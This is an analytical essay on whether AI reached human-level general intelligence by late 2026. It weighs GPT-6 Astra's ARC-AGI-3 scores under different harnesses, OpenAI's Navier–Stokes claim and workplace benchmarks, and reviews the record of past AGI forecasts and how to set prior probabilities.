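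*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence (2026)* offers a way to describe AI's abilities without settling whether AI has reached human level. It holds that AI is superhuman in some areas and subhuman in others, and that general intelligence is not a single capacity that can be measured on one scale. People who accept this view have little reason to expect a clear date on which machines reached human level.

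The sides also disagree about whether the models can handle novelty, and experiments can help with that.

### The announcements of September 2026

At the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters that in a few years people would date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. According to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), he emphasized Astra's ability to operate a computer, filling in forms and working through spreadsheets. Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted that "AGI has arrived". TechSpot notes that this was his second such declaration of the year. In the first, he cited the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw.

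Marcus replied within hours that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*. Brockman did cite a high test score, but he never said what score would count as AGI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI an irrelevant marketing term. Brockman and Huang both have a commercial interest in the claim, but that does not make it false.

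The AGI Society, which has a journal and a conference on the subject, tried to supply the missing standard. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) admits that no generally accepted test exists and compares Astra's published results with tests that researchers have proposed over the years, from the Turing test to the ten Marcus–Brundage tasks. The society found evidence for some of the proposed components of general intelligence but no direct evaluation of Astra on others. For the Turing test, it could cite only results from earlier GPT models.

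TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Fortune compared archived versions of OpenAI's launch announcement and found that five figures had changed. Astra's hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, used the word "benchmaxxing" for running a test repeatedly under different conditions until the score improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI gave a more innocent explanation, saying that scores routinely shift in the last hours before a launch because the model and test set-up are still changing.

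The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ran its own tests, and Astra scored 61 on its general index, the same as OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and five points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The lack of improvement on a broad index is hard to reconcile with the beginning of a new era, though one index can easily fail to reflect a real gain in a particular ability. Astra did make a large gain on ARC-AGI-3, the test Brockman had pointed to.

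### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple-looking video games made to measure how well a system learns something new. The player sees a coloured grid, gets no instructions, and has to work out the controls, rules and goal by trying things. Later levels combine the same rules in harder ways. *Schema (2026)* lists 25 public games, 55 semi-private games that the organisers use for their own evaluations, and 55 private competition games. Companies cannot train directly on the last two groups because those games are unpublished, but they can practise on the public games and build others like them.

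The score depends on how many actions a player needs. *ARC-AGI-3 (2026)*, the paper that introduced the test, compares each completed level with a human baseline, roughly the median number of actions among people who finished it:

level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

If the baseline is 10 actions and the AI takes 100, it scores (10/100)², or 1%. The maximum for a level is 115%, later levels count for more, and the final score is an average over the games. The formula counts only moves in the game, not the computation behind each move, so it measures how much experience a player needs.

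Someone who needs 40% more actions than the baseline on every level gets about 51% on this scale, so a score of 50% does not mean half as capable as a person. OpenAI estimated from the official records that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best model scored 0.37%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. This result came a month after the Nature article and weakened Chen and colleagues' case, because the models they thought had passed the expert level could barely play games that untrained people could solve. Chollet said at the time that rapid improvement would represent real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*.

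The improvement came within six months. On the standard set-up, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%, and Astra reached 62.7%. But OpenAI advertised a score of 99.9% for Astra. Both of Astra's scores are genuine and come from the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test. They differ because of the harness, the software around a model that feeds it the test and handles its memory and actions.

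OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published in July, identifies two problems with the official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also began deleting the oldest parts of the record once it passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI's engineers kept the reasoning and replaced the deletions with "compaction", in which the system summarises a long history. These two changes raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

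ARC Prize tested Astra both ways on the semi-private games. Its Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to write, while its Provider Adapter harness preserves the hidden reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores for each level of reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts:

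| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The table also suggests an innocent explanation for one of the changes Fortune found. OpenAI's draft announcement gave 98.6%, the adapter score at maximum effort, and the published version gave a figure close to the adapter score at high effort.

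The Standard harness is fairer for comparing companies' models because it treats them all the same way. TNW points out that many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with the adapter to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% under the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. For comparing Astra with people, there is a good case for the adapter, because a person playing a game remembers her reasoning from one turn to the next. ARC Prize still thinks that a future AGI should manage under the Standard conditions, where it has to decide for itself what to write down.

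A harness can also include human knowledge of a particular game. In tests with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-built harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one. This objection barely applies to the adapter, because its memory and summaries contain no hints about any game. The adapter also doesn't fully explain Astra's score. Similar settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score to only 38.3%, though on a different set of games, so most of the remaining difference probably comes from Astra itself.

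With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. It also kept notes in a compact notation of its own, recording the positions of objects, the rules it had inferred and its plans. This is evidence against the view that the models can only repeat patterns from their training data.

The result is less impressive given its cost. ARC Prize spent $18,817 on the 99.9% run, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. It paid human testers less than $20 per game.

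ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, and said when it launched the test that a perfect score would not prove that a system had reached AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The test's games sample a small part of that ability. Unlike most real work, they have a fixed format, consistent rules and goals with a definite end. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that the test measures fluid intelligence and adaptive efficiency, which are only part of human intelligence. He was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't.

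*What General Intelligence Requires (2026)* makes the same objection to benchmarks in general, that none assesses everything general intelligence needs. But an incomplete test can still change people's minds. After the Astra result, Chollet said progress had been twice as fast as he predicted and moved his forecast for AGI earlier, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026). His revised forecast is more telling than Huang's post because he designed the test to expose what models could not do.

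### The Navier–Stokes claim

Within days of the announcements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics. The equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem is to prove either that a three-dimensional flow that starts smooth always stays smooth or that it can break down. If the proof is right, an AI system has made the kind of discovery that Chen and colleagues put in their superhuman level.

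OpenAI attributes the proof to an internal model more capable than Astra, and says it used Astra to formalise and verify the result. Formalising a proof means rewriting it so that software can check every step. Such a check is much stronger evidence than a model's own assessment of its proof, but mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the problem they wanted solved. When the AGI Society published its comparison on 10 September, only OpenAI had verified the proof.

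OpenAI also credits GPT-5.6 Sol with solving the cycle double cover conjecture. The conjecture is that any network of points and lines that can't be split by removing a single line has a collection of closed loops that together use every line exactly twice. OpenAI reports that Astra scored about 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard problems with checkable answers.

These results make it hard to say that the models merely recombine what they have read. They are weaker evidence of human-level AI, because mathematics is only one field and its answers are unusually easy to check. The AGI Society also cautions against adding up the achievements of different systems. The Navier–Stokes proof came from one system and the ARC-AGI-3 score from another, and a single system may not be able to do everything that several can do between them.

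### Evidence from paid work

The employment test requires a system to do acceptable work across Nilsson's long list of jobs. No one has tested Astra on that list, but several benchmarks use tasks that employers pay for.

AutomationBench tests whether an agent can carry out multi-step business workflows across different applications. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 41.4%, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. This fits poorly with Brockman's emphasis on computer use, since an office would not consider an assistant that completed four in ten such workflows a replacement for its staff. Astra did better on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, with 72.6%, and on Agents' Last Exam, a set of professional tasks, with 59.3%.

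OpenAI created GDPval in 2025 to compare models with professionals in 44 occupations across nine sectors. Experienced workers wrote tasks based on their own jobs, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other experts then compared the model's work with a professional's without knowing which was which. In the first results, they rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the professional's 47.6% of the time. But the model received a complete assignment and had one attempt, whereas people at work often have to find out what the client wants and revise what they hand in.

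In a late October report on Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores, EconoTimes (2026) observed that OpenAI had published no GDPval result for the model. The omission is conspicuous because OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, and GDPval is the company's own measure of such work. On a version of the test run by Artificial Analysis, Astra scored lower than its predecessor, by roughly 80 Elo points according to TNW. A gap of that size means the higher-rated model should win about 61% of head-to-head comparisons. Astra also did worse on customer support and on reasoning over long documents, but gained about 80 points on long-running knowledge work.

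The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on whole projects. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI collected 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, animation, game design and data analysis. The average project had taken a person nearly 29 hours. Each agent received the same brief and files as the freelancer, and human graders decided whether a reasonable client would accept the work. In the first results, from October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

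That result came a few weeks after the 47.6% on GDPval, so the models had hardly changed, but the work was longer, used more kinds of files and allowed no credit for a nearly finished job. Both figures are a year old, and neither sets a limit on what current models can do. But the gap between them is a reason not to read a score on separate tasks as the fraction of jobs that AI can do.

### Slow adoption and what it means

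Quattrociocchi and colleagues also find the economic evidence hard to reconcile with general intelligence. They cite 2023 research on how few occupational tasks AI could reliably perform, an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, and a 2025 report that only a minority of firms saw meaningful returns from AI. The 2023 research is weak evidence about models released three years later, and Acemoglu's figure is a forecast. The 2025 report is better evidence, but returns can be low for reasons other than a lack of ability.

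Narayanan and Kapoor describe those causes in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish four stages, each with its own speed limit: inventing new AI methods, building products, deciding to use them, and slowly reorganising work around them. Electricity is their main historical example. Factory owners who swapped a steam engine for an electric motor gained little at first. The large gains came decades later, after they had rebuilt their factories around many small motors and retrained their workers.

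They expect AI to be slower still where mistakes are dangerous. A widely used hospital tool for predicting sepsis looked good in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases when outside researchers checked it. They also distinguish trying AI from depending on it. About 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

The evidence on jobs does not clearly show a general transformation either. In August 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford reported, using payroll records, that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% since late 2022 relative to less exposed ones. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and could rule out average effects on pay or hours larger than 1% through 2024. The two results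 are compatible if employers adjust first by hiring fewer beginners. But other factors, such as higher interest rates, can also hurt young Americans' job prospects, and the Stanford team could control for only some of them.

Chen and colleagues reply that speed, efficiency and profitability may result from general intelligence but are not part of it. A talented immigrant does not become less intelligent because no local employer recognises their qualifications. Nilsson's test likewise does not depend on whether employers have adopted the machines. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept this reply, because their theory predicts slow change even if the technology is very capable.

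The reply answers arguments based only on adoption figures, but it doesn't explain every disappointing result. Some firms hold back because of regulation or old software, and others because the system makes too many mistakes. The Remote Labor Index distinguishes these causes better than any adoption survey. A client who orders an animation from a freelancer needs only a usable file and doesn't have to rebuild a factory or retrain staff, so slow adoption doesn't explain why agents failed on 97.5% of such projects in 2025.

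## How past predictions turned out

The most common reason people give for ignoring a prediction of near-term human-level AI is that experts have said for decades that it was about twenty years away, and have been wrong every time. This argument takes the outside view, which judges a new forecast by the record of similar ones, so it is only as good as its account of what people actually predicted.

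### The twenty-year pattern

Most of the evidence for the pattern comes from *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012). The paper used 257 statements about the future of AI, dating back to the 1950s, that two researchers had compiled for the Singularity Institute (now MIRI). Of these, 95 addressed when human-level AI would arrive.

The predictions came in different forms, so Armstrong reduced each one to a single year. He took the midpoint of a range and the median answer from a group of experts. If someone gave a date only for a partial AI or a superintelligence, he used that date unchanged, because the two kinds were about equally common. Phrases such as "within thirty years" required a judgement call. A prediction of AI "within about 100 years" could be charted fifty years earlier than a prediction of AI "in about 100 years", although the two probably meant much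 the same thing.

The predicted dates varied widely, and gaps of fifty years were common. But 34 of the 95 (36%) fell between 16 and 25 years after the person made the prediction, more than in any other period of that length. One popular explanation is that twenty years is soon enough to make the predictor's work seem important and far enough off that nobody can prove them wrong during their career. The fifteen predictions that had failed by 2012 showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that newer predictions probably suffered from the same biases.

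The pattern is real but weaker than the saying suggests, because nearly two-thirds of the predictions fell outside the window. Fifteen failures are also too few to reveal much about the shape of a distribution. Many of the predicted dates, such as 2032 for someone who said "twenty years" in 2012, have not arrived yet.

### The spreadsheet error

Armstrong and Sotala also compared 62 expert predictions with 33 from non-experts and found that the two groups had almost the same spread of dates. This suggested that the experts were no better than anyone else at predicting AI.

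The finding came from a misread spreadsheet. AI Impacts noticed that the published data had no column for whether a person was an expert. One column recorded how each person had reached their prediction, and 62 rows were labeled "expert authority", which matched the number of supposed experts. The label seems to have meant that the prediction relied on unexplained expert intuition, either the predictor's own or someone else's. The AI researchers Goertzel and Hutter were therefore counted as non-experts, and the journalist Brad Darrach as an expert. Kurzweil and Good each appeared in both groups. Sotala agreed that this must have happened.

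AI Impacts had already sorted the predictors by occupation, and Armstrong recounted the predictions using those groups:

| Group | Expected AI in 10 to 25 years | Expected AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

So the groups do differ, though the numbers in each are small. AGI researchers were much more optimistic than other AI researchers, perhaps because people who think a goal is within reach are more likely to work on it. The correction doesn't show that any of the groups forecasts well. Armstrong and Sotala also distrusted experts because experts get almost no feedback on predictions of this kind, and that reason did not depend on the spreadsheet.

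AI Impacts also cleaned the data, as its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* explains. It removed duplicates, survey results, repeated predictions by the same person within ten years, and statements that were not really about general AI. It also added a few predictions that the compilers had missed, which left 65. Predictions from before and after 2000 gave similar lengths of time until AI, which fits the saying, but most of the 65 date from within twenty years of one another, so the similarity is not surprising. The median was thirty years, and all six predictions from before 1980 were shorter than that. This would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time, so the pioneers do seem to have been more optimistic than their successors.

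A second popular charge, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death, appears to be false. Kevin Kelly of Wired magazine named this supposed tendency the Maes–Garreau law. Using the same data, Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy in 55 cases, and in only 12 did the predicted date fall within five years of the expected death. If the wish to see AI in their lifetimes shaped people's predictions, older people would predict shorter waits, but AI Impacts found a correlation of −0.017 between age and predicted waiting time, which is practically zero.

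### Who publishes predictions

People who announce a date for human-level AI are not typical of the people who have thought about it. Someone who expects it soon has something exciting to say, while someone who expects it in 150 years has little reason to write an article. Someone who thinks it is impossible gives no date, so their view is missing from the data.

AI Impacts measured this effect by comparing the public statements with seven surveys of roughly similar people. About half of the surveys gave later dates than the statements, and the rest gave about the same dates. The overall difference was around a decade. In a survey at a 2009 AGI conference, for example, the median answer was 2040, compared with 2033 for public statements by AGI researchers. The true gap may be larger, because someone who writes that AI will exist by 2060 may expect it much earlier.

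The collection also drew on a narrow set of people. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied the history of AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, found that three sources supplied about 70% of the 65 predictions. Five came from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit circle of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from interviews that one blogger, Alexander Kruel, conducted in 2011 and 2012. One of the 1990s futurists had co-founded MIRI, which commissioned the search. Muehlhauser suspects that people with contacts among machine-learning researchers would have found rather different predictions.

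A 1972 poll gives a better idea of what ordinary researchers thought. *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973) reported the views of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. According to Muehlhauser, 27% expected adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years.

Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, points out that the median answer, fifty years, was longer than the median in almost every survey since. Taken at face value, the poll shows that nearly three-quarters of these scientists expected no human-level AI for at least forty years. But they seem to have had only five answers to choose from, so some who chose fifty years may have been thinking of thirty-five. Michie did not explain how the respondents were selected, and nobody asked them how confident they were. Even so, Grace counts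 63 respondents, compared with only eleven other predictions from before 1980 in the original collection. Armstrong's chart shows all 63 as a single point because he reduced each group to its median member.

Muehlhauser also found that the claim nearly disappeared for two decades. The collection contains only three individual predictions made between 1971 and 1992, all based on the growth of computing power. Companies made extravagant promises in the 1980s, but mostly about expert systems, which are programs that imitate a specialist's decisions in one narrow field.

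Some of the most famous failed predictions look different in context. In a 1970 Life magazine article, Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being was three to eight years away. Minsky denied having said it, and the article carelessly called Alan Turing "Ronald". Muehlhauser traces Simon's remark that machines would be able to do any work a man can do to 1960, and notes that in the same passage Simon expected people to keep an advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment.

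Other predictions deserved their bad reputation. In 1957 Simon expected a computer to be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty for one to beat the champion in a match. In 1962 Good guessed that a machine would set off an explosion in science in 1978. By 1970 he had moved the date to about 1994, give or take ten years, so it had receded by 16 years in eight. His predictions fit the saying about receding dates, but they don't represent the whole field.

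### When sceptics were wrong

Sceptics have had failures too, including Lighthill's remark about handwriting recognition. In his 1965 paper, Dreyfus emphasised how badly computers played chess. Two years later he lost a game to Mac Hack, a program written at MIT. But he had been describing the programs of the day and had not predicted how long they would stay weak.

Muehlhauser expected Dreyfus's paper to be poor, but after reading it he thought its criticisms of 1960s methods were largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. He also noticed that Dreyfus often wrote that a "digital computer" could not do something when he meant a computer programmed with the methods of the time. Dreyfus was usually right about those methods, but his wording turned the claim into a much riskier prediction about every future program.

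In *six or seven predictions for ai 2026*, Marcus counts 16 of his 17 "high confidence" predictions about 2025 as correct, and predicts that AGI will not arrive in 2026 or 2027. He doubted that many people would still publicly disagree with the AGI prediction, but Brockman and Huang did so in September. The prediction may well be right under most of the stricter definitions of AGI. His score is less informative than it looks, because he chose and marked the predictions himself, and a forecaster can score well by predicting that difficult things will not happen within a year.

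Marcus did worse on mathematics. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, forecast that AI would progress very rapidly in the subject, and Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports the exchange and counts Schmidt among the few people who got this right. By October 2026 OpenAI was claiming to have solved hundreds of open mathematical problems.

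### Brooks's seven sins and his scorecard

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who once ran MIT's AI laboratory and co-founded the company that makes Roomba vacuum cleaners, has tried to explain why AI predictions go wrong. Brooks (2017), in *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI*, describes seven mistakes:

- overestimating what a technology will do in the short run and underestimating it in the long run
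- imagining a future technology so powerful that it might as well be magic, so that nobody can argue about its limits
- seeing a machine do one task and assuming it has all the abilities of a person who can do that task
- using "suitcase words" such as "learn", which cover many different abilities
- assuming that exponential growth will continue
- picturing one startling invention in a world where nothing else has changed, as films do
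- underestimating how long people take to adopt a technology after someone has demonstrated it

Only the first mistake clearly includes pessimism. Brooks (2025) illustrates it with Edmund Berkeley, who in 1949 expected machines to work as stenographers, translators and psychiatrists. Brooks thinks machines can now do the first two jobs, about 75 years later.

Wladawsky-Berger (2024) quotes Brooks's warning that some apparently exponential trends are not exponential, and that real ones can stop suddenly when they reach a physical limit or when continuing is no longer worthwhile. This is true, but it doesn't help anyone decide when a particular trend will stop. Similarly, readers can use the list as a whole to see where a forecast might be weak, but not to work out how many years to add to it.

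On 1 January 2018 Brooks also published his own dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight, and promised to score them every year until 2050. He predicted that some things would happen "by" a certain year, but most "no earlier than" a certain year. He labelled others "not in my lifetime", which he defines as not before 2050.

In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, the latest yearly edition, Brooks (2026) concludes that his predictions held up pretty well but were a little too optimistic overall. For example, he had expected a conversational system with long-term memory to be in use by 2025, and says this hasn't happened. He had also expected that by now a laboratory robot could carry a parcel from a van to inside a front door, but he has seen nothing close.

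In 2018 he predicted that the next big thing in AI would emerge between 2023 and 2027 and that researchers had already published work on it. Both parts came true, though he admits that he was lucky with the date and had no idea it would be language models. So his record is good on how slowly robots enter homes and streets, but he predicted little about how quickly AI would learn to write, program or do mathematics. His predictions closest to human-level AI remain open. He expects no robot before 2048 that seems as intelligent as a dog, and none before 2050 that understands people as well as a six-year-old does.

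Brooks's marking of his own predictions has two weaknesses. A "no earlier than" prediction counts as correct whether the machine arrives a year after the given date or never. He also uses a category called "hemming and hawing" for things that seem to have arrived early but differ from what their makers promised. *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, his mid-2026 update, gives Waymo's driverless taxis as an example, because staff can still send the cars instructions remotely. The distinction is reasonable, but it lets him count predictions as accurate that a stricter marker might not.

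He doesn't always interpret the rules in his own favour. For his prediction that fifty large American cities would not have driverless taxis before 2028, he decided to count services like Waymo's, which made it easier to prove him wrong. He then graded this and six other predictions before their dates arrived, leaving 19 open. He counted six of the seven as correct. The other was that companies would be flying tourists on suborbital trips more than once a week by 2026, and he admitted that he had been too optimistic.

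### Scored forecasts of recent progress

Forecasting tournaments avoid some of these problems because the participants answer the same questions in advance and give probabilities. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity with 169 people. Some were experts on the threats, and the others were superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting world events. The organisers set 172 questions, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the first 38 with known answers.

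Four of these concerned the performance of AI systems. The table shows how much probability each group had given to what actually happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
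| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. But four results are a small sample, and they are not independent, because the same improvements in language models contributed to all of them.

The forecasters underestimated progress in AI, but they greatly overestimated progress in green hydrogen and in machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. In 2024 such machines captured about 0.01 million tonnes, while the median forecast was 0.32 million among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts.

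Over all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. Neither group's members beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions asked about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's answers improved accuracy a good deal, but not enough to beat the trend rule.

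Todd, who co-founded the careers advice group 80,000 Hours, compared forecasts with the following 18 months of progress. He had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and he later joined the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, which supplied many of the questions. His article compares his own answers with those of researchers, superforecasters and the public:

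| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
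| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | Median researcher: about 2054 | OpenAI's Navier–Stokes claim, September 2026 |

The last row comes from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. If the proof holds up, their forecast was off by 28 years, but Todd warns that validating the proof could take several years. He did badly on this question too, giving it a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

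In three of his five formal forecasts, the result fell within the range he had given. In the other two, progress was much faster than he had predicted. He blames two mistakes. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he often guessed halfway between the faster trend and the older, slower one. He also treated benchmark scores as if they rose by equal steps. Progress similar to what raised a score from 2% to 4% may later raise it from 10% to 20%, but he had expected a rise from 10% to about 12%.

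The first mistake is some evidence against Brooks's warning about exponentials, because the people who allowed for a slowdown made less accurate predictions. But eighteen months is a short test, and the trend could still end.

Todd thinks company leaders were the main group to be too optimistic, and only slightly. His rule of thumb is that what they expected in six months took between six and 18. "Slightly" understates a delay that can triple the original estimate. If the same rule applied to Amodei's prediction of models at the level of Nobel laureates in one or two years, the range would become one to six years, but this extrapolation goes well beyond the evidence for the rule.

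Todd chose which forecasts to compare and graded his own, and his conclusion supports what he had already argued. These are reasons to check his examples, though most of them compare a number set in advance with a published result. His informal predictions from March 2025 are weaker evidence. He says three were on track and "three or four" were too slow.

Todd also discusses *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It describes very fast progress towards AGI, month by month, and many readers thought it absurd. The project has been checking the scenario against events, and Todd cites its estimate that events have moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, a development the scenario places two years after publication would take 27 to 34 months. Revenue grew faster than in the scenario. The largest AI company in the scenario was earning $38 billion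 a year in September 2026, while Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion a year at that point.

Progress has been somewhat slower than *AI 2027* described, which is a good result for such an aggressive forecast, although the scenario's own writers made that estimate. *AI 2027* describes the course of events they thought most likely, which was faster than their median forecast, so a somewhat slower pace is roughly what they expected. The scenario's boldest claims are about what happens after AI begins to do most of the research, and they can't be tested yet.

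### From test scores to human-level AI

When forecasters were wrong about AI between 2022 and 2026, they had usually expected too little progress. This gives people who dismiss every AI forecast as hype a good reason to reconsider. The forecasters who were most surprised should now expect test scores to rise faster than they previously thought.

The implications for human-level AI are less clear. Forecasting questions need a result that will be clear by a deadline, which favours tests with an answer key, and much of the work on Nilsson's list has none. The forecasters who underestimated the test scores did not also underestimate the economic effects. Todd notes that he and most others expected no large effects on economic growth or employment by now, and that they were right. Even perfect forecasts of benchmark scores would leave open how far a system with a given score is from being able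 to do a job.

In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute also found that the people who were most accurate in the short run did not share a view of the distant future. The correlations between accuracy on the first 38 questions and estimates of various catastrophes by 2100 were all close to zero. The institute was studying risks rather than the arrival date of AGI, so this is only indirect evidence, but it suggests that adopting the long-range views of the best recent forecasters would not settle much.

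One of the tournament's remaining questions is whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. The answer will depend partly on what Bostrom thinks "AGI" means.

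## What probability to start from

Forecasters have predicted advances both too early and too late, so we can't tell from their record alone how much evidence a new near-term claim needs. Many people apply the maxim, popularized by the astronomer Carl Sagan, that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. On this view, anyone who predicts human-level AI within ten years bears the burden of proof, and unless that person makes a strong case, everyone else may assume it won't happen.

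Probability theory gives the maxim a precise form. A claim's odds after new evidence equal its starting odds multiplied by how much more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. A claim that starts at one in a thousand has odds of 1 to 999, so reaching even odds takes evidence that is 999 times as likely if the claim is true. A claim that starts at 4% has odds of 1 to 24, so a factor of 24 is enough. Anyone who calls a claim extraordinary is therefore giving it a very low starting probability, and needs a reason for doing so.

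### Claims that sound too wild

In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky (2021) accepted the maxim but argued that AI transforming the world within a few decades is a less extraordinary claim than people think. He was then joint head of Open Philanthropy and pointed out that it had produced most of the research he relied on. He estimated the chance of developing AI that could automate all the human work needed to speed up science and technology as more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100.

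Karnofsky suggested that people who find a claim "too wild" usually have some simple view in mind that makes it look unlikely. When a founder says her start-up will be the next Google, for example, listeners think of all the start-ups that never became anything like Google. This gives them a low starting probability, so the founder has to explain how her company differs from the rest.

As part of his view of AI, Karnofsky thought there was a 15% to 30% chance that this century would turn out to be the most important in history. One objection is that if humanity's future is about as long as its past, there are between 1,000 and 100,000 centuries in all, so any given one has at most a 0.1% chance of being the most important. He replied that this century is plainly unusual, since the world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history, but he conceded that some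 burden of proof remained. That burden falls mainly on his claim about the century's importance, because someone can expect human-level AI soon without believing that it will decide the rest of history.

Another view starts from economic growth, which has been a few percent a year worldwide for two centuries. The AI Karnofsky described might raise it to 100% a year. He replied that growth has mostly accelerated over history, and that one extrapolation of the long trend reaches explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. He didn't treat this as a forecast, and he said the steadiness of recent growth made him especially sceptical of AI this transformative by 2036.

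Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, warned in 2007 against rejecting claims because they sound absurd. An idea sounds absurd when it is very unlike what people are used to. Unfamiliarity is often a fair guide in a stable world but a poor one to technological change, since much of ordinary life today would have sounded absurd in 1900. Karnofsky similarly called it dangerous to reject every claim that sounds wild or lacks expert consensus, because people who did live in the most important century would then miss it.

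This shows that dismissing every such claim can lead to mistakes, but so can accepting every one, because most people who have announced that their own cause would decide the future were wrong. Sounding absurd is not evidence that a claim is true. The warning means only that a feeling of absurdity can't replace an estimate of how unlikely the claim is.

### A rule for repeated failure

Tom Davidson, in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), tried to make such an estimate for Open Philanthropy. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop. Each year this person learns how much research and computing power has gone into AI, and whether AGI has arrived, but nothing about what AI systems can do. Davidson defined AGI as one or more programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. The definition leaves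 out physical work, and a collection of narrow programs, such as MIRI's "Kludge AI", could satisfy it.

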